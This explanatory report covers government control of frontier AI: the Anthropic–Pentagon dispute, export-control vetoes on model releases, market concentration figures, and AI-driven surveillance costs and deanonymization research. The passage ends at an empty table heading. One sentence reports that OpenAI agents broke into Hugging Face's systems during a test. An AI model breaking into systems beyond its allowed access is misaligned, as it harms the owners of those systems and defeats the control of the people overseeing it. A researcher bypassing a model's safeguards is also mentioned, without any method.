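# State control of advanced AI for surveillance and influence, and whether slowing AI concentrates power

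## What are the two claims, and who makes them?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can write, program, interpret images and carry out long tasks on their own. Governments buy, regulate and compete over these systems. Much of the political argument about who should control them concerns two claims that people often make together.

The *monopoly claim* holds that a government with sole control of highly capable AI could watch and persuade its population more than any state has before. The *slowdown claim* holds that policies meant to slow AI bring such a monopoly closer, or leave the technology with a few companies. A person can consistently hold either claim without the other.

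| | Accepts the slowdown claim | Rejects the slowdown claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the monopoly claim** | Sole state control is dangerous and slowing AI leads towards it, so developers should keep building and spread the results. | Sole state control is dangerous, but a race leads there at least as surely, so a slowdown may be the safer course. |
| **Rejects the monopoly claim** | AI adds little to what states can already do, but slowing it still shelters a few firms from competition. | AI adds little to state power and a slowdown would hardly change who holds it, so the case for slowing rests on other grounds, such as accidents or lost benefits. |

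The slowdown claim covers two different outcomes, a cartel of companies or a state monopoly, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Concentration, meaning how few actors hold a capability or decide on its use, can rise among firms while the government has little say, or inside a government while dozens of firms stay in business.

### Training, running and the role of chips

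An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values, feed in huge quantities of text and other data, and adjust the numbers a little after each batch so that the model's predictions improve. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and finish tasks. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months.

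Running the finished model is separate from training it. The model's numbers stay fixed, and each answer uses only a little chip time. But a government that wanted a model to read every message its citizens sent would need a large number of chips for that too.

*Compute*, the specialists' term for chips and processing time, makes AI easier to control than most software. Anyone can copy an ordinary program for free and send it anywhere, but chips fill buildings and draw a noticeable amount of electricity, and inspectors can count them. Very few companies can make the best ones. Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum-computing engineer who founded an AI chip company, listed the narrow points of the supply chain in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*: Nvidia, the dominant chip supplier; TSMC, which manufactures the chips in Taiwan; and ASML, which makes the lithography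 machines that TSMC needs. He argued that whoever takes over any one of those points more or less captures the field. Verdon meant this as a warning, but people who want to limit AI training find the same fact encouraging, since officials can enforce a limit only if they can find the hardware.

Cost already keeps most would-be developers out, even without legal restrictions. AI capital spending was about $450 billion in 2025 and is projected to reach $700–870 billion in 2026, according to an opinion column at PJ Media.

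Control through compute weakens once a developer publishes a model's parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter this open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. The same column describes the law firm Latham & Watkins building a system to run open-weight models on its own Nvidia servers, where only its staff can use them.

### What would count as a state monopoly

A state monopoly exists when one government alone decides who may build or use the most capable AI, whether or not it owns the companies that build it. It comes in three degrees.

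Ownership is the most complete form of state control. The government nationalises the developers, in whole or in part, and directs what they build. Owning one developer among several would not be enough, since the others could still sell to anyone.

Under exclusive access, the companies stay private, but only the government and whoever it favours may use their strongest models, while the public gets weaker versions or none.

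A veto leaves ownership and sales in private hands, but nobody may train, release or use a frontier model if the government objects. This is the loosest degree of control and the hardest to recognise, because no clear line separates it from ordinary regulation or from informal pressure. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that his company had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before going ahead with a release, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Such influence is not a veto if the company could have refused and still released the model, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it could.

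The monopoly claim only requires a government to control AI within its own borders. A veto in Washington would not bind Beijing, but each government would mostly watch and persuade its own people.

### Ways of slowing AI

A deceleration policy is any rule or agreement meant to slow the growth of AI capability. The newest kind, pacing, comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked for slower capability gains so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up, but he did not ask companies to stop training.

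| Policy | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training of models above a stated level, for a fixed or open-ended time | Developers able to reach that level | The developers, if voluntary; otherwise governments |
| Cap | The compute or capability that a model may reach | Developers, and possibly owners of large chip clusters | Governments, or an international body that can count chips |
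| Licensing | Training or release without official permission | Developers above a threshold | A regulator |
| Pacing | The rate of capability gains, while training continues | Frontier companies | The companies and governments, with outside evaluators checking |
| Ban | Building a named kind of system at all | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Courts and police; between countries, treaty inspectors |

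The last column shows who enforces the limit, which determines which half of the slowdown claim is at stake. Companies that enforce a limit among themselves risk forming a cartel, while a ministry that enforces one gains something close to a veto. Real proposals mix the two. Outlook India notes in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that Anthropic also argues in its policy platform for government authority to intervene in the deployment of systems that present significant risks, which is close to licensing.

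### How the argument developed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. *AI's great "pause" debate*, an Axios collection of early reactions, includes the slowdown claim. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that there was no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in, and that a government pause would be anti-competitive. Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office, doubted that there was any single way to shut AI development down. Ng was worried about competition and innovation, not surveillance.

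That December, Verdon combined the two claims on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Until *Forbes* revealed his identity the same month, he had posted as Based Beff Jezos, the best-known voice of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. He argued that the big AI companies and the government share an interest, and that if they get too close, they could form a "government backed AI cartel" with absolute power over the people, because nobody else would have their own AI. He said good leaders would not prevent this, because a centralised structure becomes a target and someone else eventually takes it over. He therefore called for a "separation of AI and state". He counted among the biggest existential risks a future in which only a few companies and the government have AI, and could even persuade the public that it had never existed.

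He took the underlying model from quantum computing, where engineers spread information over many parts of a machine so that damage to one part does not destroy the information. A society in which a few people control many systems has no such protection. His example was OpenAI, which a few board members had nearly brought down a few weeks earlier. He wanted a rough balance of capabilities, with openly available models not far behind those of the leading companies, and legal liability for whoever deploys a system that does harm. He thought the market would then favour reliable AI more efficiently than rules that the big companies had helped to write.

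The host, Lex Fridman, put it to Verdon that either slowing AI or speeding it up could centralise or decentralise power. Verdon never really answered this. Later in the conversation he said that competition had held so far, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral. He also conceded that AI was leaning towards centralisation, because training needs so much compute and data in one place, and predicted a correction. That correction has yet to happen at the frontier. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto judged in September 2026 that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated progress there. No government had imposed a pause in the meantime. An oligopoly can evidently form without a slowdown, which weakens Verdon's case against slowing down but not his case against a close partnership between those firms and the state.

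The best-known testimony that a government wanted such a partnership comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and it is his account alone. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in November 2024 that Biden administration officials had described their plans to him that spring. In the extract published as Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he summed these up as "full government control", with a small number of large companies under the state and no point in founding new ones. He told the journalist Bari Weiss much the same soon afterwards. PJ Media quotes him as saying that officials described AI as "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". He introduced the most quoted image, of companies wrapped in a "government cocoon", as a paraphrase, so officials may not have used the phrase. If his account is accurate,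 the firms would stay private and the state would decide who could enter the market.

Little is known about the officials' side. TechCrunch, in *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), pointed out that nobody knew whom he had met or how they remembered the conversation, and that Biden's public measures were milder than what Andreessen described. A few months before the Rogan interview, on a podcast quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz named two people they had met at the White House, the chief of staff Jeff Zients and the national security adviser Jake Sullivan. That does not show that either man made the remarks. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, has since described the administration's work as a foundation for a technology that would arrive only after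 it left office. His account is hard to reconcile with a finished plan to pick the winners, though officials could still have spoken loosely in a meeting.

Altman came closest to rebutting the account. He told Weiss, "I don't think it's true," according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in a room with the administration and other companies and had never heard anything like it. He had a reason to deny the story, since he would have run one of the protected companies, but he was hardly covering for the administration, which he thought too incompetent for such a scheme. Andreessen had interests too. His firm invests in start-ups, and The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reported that he had given at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump political committees. The account has not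 been refuted, but it remains one interested witness's memory of unnamed people.

It has persisted in politics all the same. In October 2025 David Sacks, the Trump White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025). Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they were meant to restrain. In March 2026, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks endorsed Andreessen's story as "True" and added that Biden's AI staff had gone on to work for Anthropic.

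On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay on pacing. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the research that produces more capable AI (recursive self-improvement), and during a test a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name", referring to Amodei's request for waivers from competition law. Sacks asked why companies that wanted to slow down did not simply do so.

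Company heads and the government had switched positions since Andreessen's meetings, with the companies now asking for limits and the government refusing them. The Straits Times reported in *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* that President Trump dismissed the risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Alberto quotes China's *Global Times*, which described the proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The same essay was thus accused of supporting a monopoly both for a few firms and for the United States.

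### The main camps

Accelerationists such as Verdon and Andreessen accept both claims, and want AI built quickly and held widely.

Libertarian and free-market analysts distrust the alliance of regulators and large firms more than they distrust the technology. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to Amodei. According to the theory, rules succeed when moralists and profiteers both want them, and the article adds that Amodei is both.

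Safety advocates who want a slowdown think losing control of AI is a greater danger than concentrating that control. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying hard to reach an international deal.

Other safety advocates share that worry about AI but fear that a slowdown would give the lead to someone less careful or less free. Amodei partly agrees with both groups. He wants to pace AI development, but in a passage that Lifland quotes, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

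People on the left who want public ownership think private concentration of power is already doing harm, and they would put the companies or their compute under democratic control. Public ownership would also need safeguards, because if one government owned every frontier developer, it would have a complete state monopoly.

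## Who controls advanced AI now, and how far does government control reach?

Private companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. Whether they form a tight oligopoly depends on what one counts, and people who argue about concentration often count different things.

### How concentrated the industry is

American competition authorities measure concentration among firms with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each firm's share of a market, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

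HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The concentration score is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a market with one seller scores 10,000 and a market with four equal firms scores 2,500 (4 × 25²). Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. The authorities treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The economist Akimitsu (2026) placed each step of the AI supply chain on this scale in *Artificial Intelligence*, using figures as of July 2026.

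| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
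| Most advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 |

The low score for models comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to whichever model the user chooses. That traffic excludes anyone who pays OpenAI or Anthropic directly, so the big companies' true shares are probably larger. Akimitsu also gives an index for the organisations that produce frontier models, and that field looks even less concentrated, at about 490 in 2025, which is equivalent to about twenty developers of equal size. But that sample contains 164 models from one year. Many firms can build a strong model, but very few can compete at the very top, where Alberto saw two American companies dominating.

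Counting by country gives a very different result. The index for developers' nationality rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, which is equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. The 2026 figure is provisional and covers only part of the year. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones released 68. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

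In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders estimate that open-source and Chinese competitors trail the leading labs by only a few months. A government that shut its public out of the best American models would gain a head start of months, unless it could also suppress open models. The short lag also makes a company's refusal to help a government less effective. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh expects that by 2028 officials could run an open model good enough to take notes on a camera feed, even if every leading lab had refused to help them.

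Governments have much tighter control upstream, over chips and the materials used to make them, and this control works through supply more than price. Gallium is a tiny share of a chip's cost, so a higher price barely affects chipmakers, but they can't make chips that need gallium without it. China began licensing gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The United States has export controls on chips. Neither government controls the whole supply chain, though, because the lithography machines come from a Dutch company and 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan.

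### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. Anthropic's Claude models went into classified systems. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Al Jazeera, as cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

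That same month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but it still forbade "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on the 26th. These dates come from the appeals court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth's order concerned the department's AI contracts in general, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same clause.

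Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to hand over its technology under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national security. He had also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials had normally applied only to firms tied to foreign adversaries. He chose the label. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors would have to cut commercial ties with the company. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Claude.

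Pentagon officials argued that once the military buys a tool, it must be free to use it for anything the law allows, and that a vendor should not choose among lawful operations. One argument for this position is that Congress and the courts already set the limits, and voters can replace the people who act within them, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. Another is that "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapon" are vague terms, so a supplier that interprets them for itself could withdraw in the middle of a war. Dwarkesh, who condemns what the Pentagon did next, says that in its place he would probably have turned down the contract. He compares it to a SpaceX contract under which Musk could cut off the military's Starlink satellite service if he judged a war unauthorised.

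Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued in November that Anthropic's restrictions reached well into ordinary military work. He said on CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). If he described the terms correctly, they prohibited more than the two uses that the courts recorded.

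Anthropic's supporters answer that "lawful" offers less protection than it seems. American law lets agencies buy or otherwise obtain much personal data from banks, phone carriers and internet companies without a warrant. Dwarkesh also recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) once interpreted a power to collect records "relevant" to an investigation as covering nearly every phone record in the country, with secret court approval. A company that had agreed to all lawful uses could hardly have objected. His main complaint, however, is about the punishment. The Pentagon could have bought from a competitor, but it also tried to damage Anthropic's other business.

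Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and struck it down on 27 August, ruling for Anthropic on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin found that officials had punished the company for publicly criticising them and had given it no chance to respond. She also found their conduct contradictory. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply the military, and the government was still discussing work with its Mythos model. She wrote that Claude was "no riskier to the national security than any other 'black box'" model (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk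 Designation Is Illegal*).

The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 procurement security law. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He reasoned that because the company builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more and block work the contract allowed. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain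 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning would cover nearly any AI supplier, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

Anthropic similarly argued, when it asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreigners so far that it could apply to any contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in early December.

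For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work, while other agencies and the public can still use it. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it has kept both restrictions, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing on record. The episode is poor evidence of a state monopoly, because the government made refusal expensive but did not get the company to give in, and an American court ruled against the government. A smaller firm that depended on defence work might well have given in.

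### Who decides when a model comes out

Officials came closer to a veto in June 2026, through export controls rather than military contracts. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government before model releases. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying the company needed a licence before letting any foreign person use its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees in its American offices. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*).

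Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help hackers, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Anthropic called the matter a narrow misunderstanding and said that models already on sale could do the same. The government never published the letter, and Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that nearly everything known about it was second-hand. The letter's legal basis was new because Commerce had not previously treated answering a user's question over the internet as an export.

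On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos (first reported in Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models the same day to a small group whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Altman said he disliked officials picking the customers. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

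A letter from one department kept a leading American model from the public for eighteen days, and for the last few of those days only people on a government list could use it. In the previous section's terms, this was a veto followed by a brief period of exclusive access, but it covered only one company's models.

In *Locked Down*, the analyst Leicht argues that such episodes have lasting effects even when officials back down. He notes that the government had already stopped Anthropic from widening Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos, and he expects no sane developer to release a frontier model unannounced again. Under the June order, the NSA helps decide which models matter for national security, and the government gets about four weeks with them before release. An agency that sees every model early can delay one by testing it slowly. The promises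 Anthropic made in exchange for getting its models back fit Leicht's account.

Companies also restrict access without any publicly known government order. When OpenAI announced the broad release of its Astra model in September, it said only trusted testers would initially get the strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

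In December the government's attention moved from products to research. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The NSA asked both companies to pause this research or leave it to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to press reports summarised in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. A British official confirmed a new and valid discovery but said it posed no immediate danger.

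The companies answered on 5 December with a joint statement. In the version published by Anthropic (2026), they said they had told the government promptly and had been in "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They announced no pause and defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed a faster move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The administration coordinated its own reassurances with theirs, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Keeping quiet about a weakness that thieves could exploit is ordinary good practice, and governments have tried to control cryptography before. But an intelligence agency now helps decide what the public learns about the abilities of unreleased models, which is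 new. No one has publicly identified any legal force behind the reported request, and it is unclear how far the companies have gone along with it.

Officials can also influence AI developers less visibly, by approving the power plants that data centres need, enforcing competition law, and buying from the chip and cloud companies that developers depend on. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power in technology, argues that exclusive federal purchasing and land deals already favour a few large AI firms. If that is right, government support is concentrating the industry in those firms even without a slowdown in AI development.

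### Should the public own the companies?

The government could also take shares in AI companies. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it a 5 percent stake, and it already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, regards such stakes, together with subsidies, export controls and security vetoes, as gradual nationalisation. He acknowledges that a company might want the government to hold a stake, as cheap insurance against harsher treatment later. But a government that owns shares in a firm it also regulates, buys from and enforces antitrust law against has an obvious reason to treat that firm leniently. Kalash would therefore put any shares in a separate fund with little or no voting power and no say over what the models produce.

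The size of a government's stake in a company matters less than the rights attached to it. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies. With half the votes in every leading developer, a government could block any decision it disliked. Unless those votes were strictly limited, the plan would amount to a state monopoly through ownership.

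The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes the most aggressive case for public ownership. AI executives say their technology is vital to national security and compare it to the atomic bomb. Ackerman takes them at their word and concludes that something so important can't belong to a handful of billionaires, since only the state is strong enough to stand up to them. In his 2025 Forever Wars essay, he proposed that when AI companies ask for a bailout, the government should use the Defense Production Act to set contract prices barely above confiscation, and perhaps take control of the data centres.

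Ackerman admits that the law may not reach that far. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills, and in 1953 Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman hopes for creative lawyers, a new clause or a friendlier court. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), published a year later, he insisted that the owners should get nothing for their companies and called this a matter of sovereignty.

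Schneier and Sanders want a gentler form of government control, and only if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the market. Public agencies modelled on the national laboratories would take over the research, and the data centres would become regulated utilities, like waterworks. Congress would supervise, and the models could be open to everyone. They wrote in August, when technology shares were falling. Anthropic's record listing three months later makes such a failure look distant for now.

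Thierer rejects all of these plans, including the small stakes. He argues that nobody knows in advance which AI designs will work and that competition is how people find out, whereas officials who own part of the industry have to pick winners. His best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air routes and fares for decades. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to run it, decided that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that the only solution was to abolish it. Thierer also worries about speech, because an official who can save a steel plant could also pressure a company to change its model's answers about the president.

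The capture argument is well supported, but it applies to any close relationship between the state and a few favoured firms, and the events of June suggest that such a relationship can develop without public shares. A more immediate problem with Ackerman's plan is that any president can use the Defense Production Act. Hegseth had already turned to it in February to overcome a company's refusal to permit mass surveillance.

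Some people with no sympathy for socialism also expect the state to take over AI, because they think of it as a weapon. They say no government would let a private company own nuclear bombs and dictate how to use them. Dwarkesh answers that AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb, and that free countries restricted industrial weapons but left the factories in private hands. He adds that a government with half a dozen suppliers has no need to seize one. That argument would be much weaker if a single company pulled far ahead. Altman, whose company would be an obvious target, said in March that nationalisation did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory", though he called a close partnership with governments very important (Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*).

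### China

Most leading Chinese developers are formally private, but they have much less room than American developers to refuse government demands. A 2017 law obliges every organisation to support state intelligence work. Rules from 2023 require providers of public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms with the internet regulator and uphold "core socialist values". Large private firms also contain Communist Party organisations. Hegseth fought for months over a contract clause, whereas a Chinese ministry would already have had the legal authority he wanted and would not have had to defend it before a judge like Lin.

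It is harder to establish how often officials use these powers on AI firms, and for what purposes, because such disputes don't reach open court, where internal memos could become public. The visible evidence is mixed. Beijing plans and funds AI infrastructure as a national project, but it also lets companies publish the parameters of strong models, which a government intent on exclusive access would be unlikely to allow. After a model is released, the regulator can still punish a company that offers an unapproved service, but it can't recall the copies.

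### How close each government is to a monopoly

Neither government has a full monopoly, and they fall short in different ways. The most capable models are in the United States, but the US government has no general power over them. It owns none of the leading developers outright, and nobody needs its permission to train a model. It can sometimes veto a release. It did so openly in June, and has since used this power mostly through consultation. The companies cooperate partly because of the June veto, and neither they nor the public know what would happen if one of them refused.

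China's government has a standing veto over AI services offered to its own public, and no independent court can check it. This is the loosest of the three degrees of monopoly. China lacks the best models and the machines for making the best chips, but that may matter less than it seems inside its borders if models a few months behind the frontier are good enough for surveillance and persuasion.

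## What does AI add to state surveillance, and does it keep rulers in power?

Governments have long collected more information than they can read. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recruited people to handle this. Counting part-time informers, it had one collaborator for every 80 to 160 inhabitants, depending on the region. Digital records later made collection much cheaper, but people still had to read the messages and watch the footage. Dwarkesh argues that this shortage of readers protects Americans where the law does not, because no agency has the staff to watch every camera feed, compare every transaction and read every message.

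Watching every security camera in the United States would take about 20 million guards, or roughly one in eight American workers. This rough estimate uses Dwarkesh's figure of 100 million cameras and assumes that one guard can follow 20 screens and that each post needs four guards to cover nights and weekends. An AI model that interprets images could do a crude version of the same job without any guards.

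### Collecting, linking, interpreting, acting

AI changes the collection of data less than it changes other parts of state surveillance. Phones, ticket offices and cameras produce records whether or not anyone analyses them. AI mostly makes more of those records worth keeping, because police had little use for an archive that nobody could search.

Linking means working out that a face, a phone, a train ticket and an online account belong to one person. Ordinary databases can do much of this. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes China's Golden Shield Project, a police system begun in 1998 that connected population registers to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Face recognition extends this tracking to people who show no identity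 card, and language models extend it to anonymous accounts.

Language models probably add most to interpretation. Older monitoring software searched for keywords, so it missed hints and flagged innocent remarks. A language model can summarise a conversation, translate it and judge whether the speakers are planning a march. But states have done great harm without this ability. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance and policing systems in six countries. One is the platform that police use in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has detained Uyghurs on a large scale. The platform gathers biometric, medical, location and communications data, but investigators found that people were chosen for detention using simple rules.

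Acting on what surveillance finds still depends mostly on people. Software can block a ticket purchase or send an alert, but officers make the arrests. By 2022, Moscow police had detained 141 people for taking part in protests after the metro's face-recognition system identified them. The city had introduced the system as a convenient way to pay. Sania and colleagues also cite cases in which police arrested former protesters just before large public holidays, when no protest had yet begun.

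### The price of watching every camera

For his cost estimate, Dwarkesh assumes that a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, or 3,153,600 frames per camera a year. Each frame takes about 1,000 tokens, the units in which models process text and images and companies charge for their use. He uses a price of $0.10 per million tokens.

Annual cost = cameras × frames per year × tokens per frame × price per token

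100,000,000 × 3,153,600 × 1,000 × $0.0000001 ≈ $31.5 billion

That is about $315 per camera. The total moves in step with the price and with the number of frames.

| Price per million tokens | One frame every ten seconds | One frame every second |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $315 billion | $3.15 trillion |
| $0.10 | $31.5 billion | $315 billion |
| $0.01 | $3.15 billion | $31.5 billion |
| $0.001 | $315 million | $3.15 billion |

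Dwarkesh says the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, which would bring the cost of watching the whole country down to about $300 million within two years. He thinks it might cost less than remodelling the White House by 2030. If the price only halved each year, the cost would still fall to about $2 billion after four years, which the American government could easily afford.

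The camera count and the token price are his own figures, and the estimate is incomplete. It covers only the model's input, while companies also charge for output, usually at a higher rate. Many cameras belong to shops and householders, so the government would have to obtain, transmit and store the video. The system would process about 10 billion tokens per second continuously, and a customer that size might not find enough chips at the list price. Someone who crosses the picture in eight seconds might not appear in any frame. A description of a man in a blue coat doesn't identify him, so the government would also need face matching, and it would need officers to follow up whatever the system flagged.

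Other omissions make the estimate too high. Simple motion detectors could discard pictures of empty car parks before a model processed them, and few police forces need to watch a whole country. At Dwarkesh's price, analysing footage from 10,000 cameras in a city centre would cost about $3.2 million a year. The main expense is now getting access to the footage and acting on it, rather than reading it.

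### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People who post under a pseudonym have mostly stayed anonymous because identifying them took too much time. A skilled investigator could often identify the writer of a few hundred comments from mentions of a job, a town and a hobby, but few writers were worth the hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, have reduced the time needed.

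The researchers mostly worked with public profiles that they had made anonymous, rather than unmasking real anonymous users. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then gave the descriptions to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

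They also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of those names to be right but could not confirm this.

Further experiments matched large sets of profiles against each other. A language model summarised what each person had revealed, software picked the most similar summaries, and a model then compared those candidates and chose one or declined to guess. The table gives the share of people the system found when the researchers set it to decline often enough that 99 percent of its guesses were right. The older method adapts a well-known attack that identified Netflix users from their film ratings.

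| Task | Candidates | Found with language models | Found with the older method |
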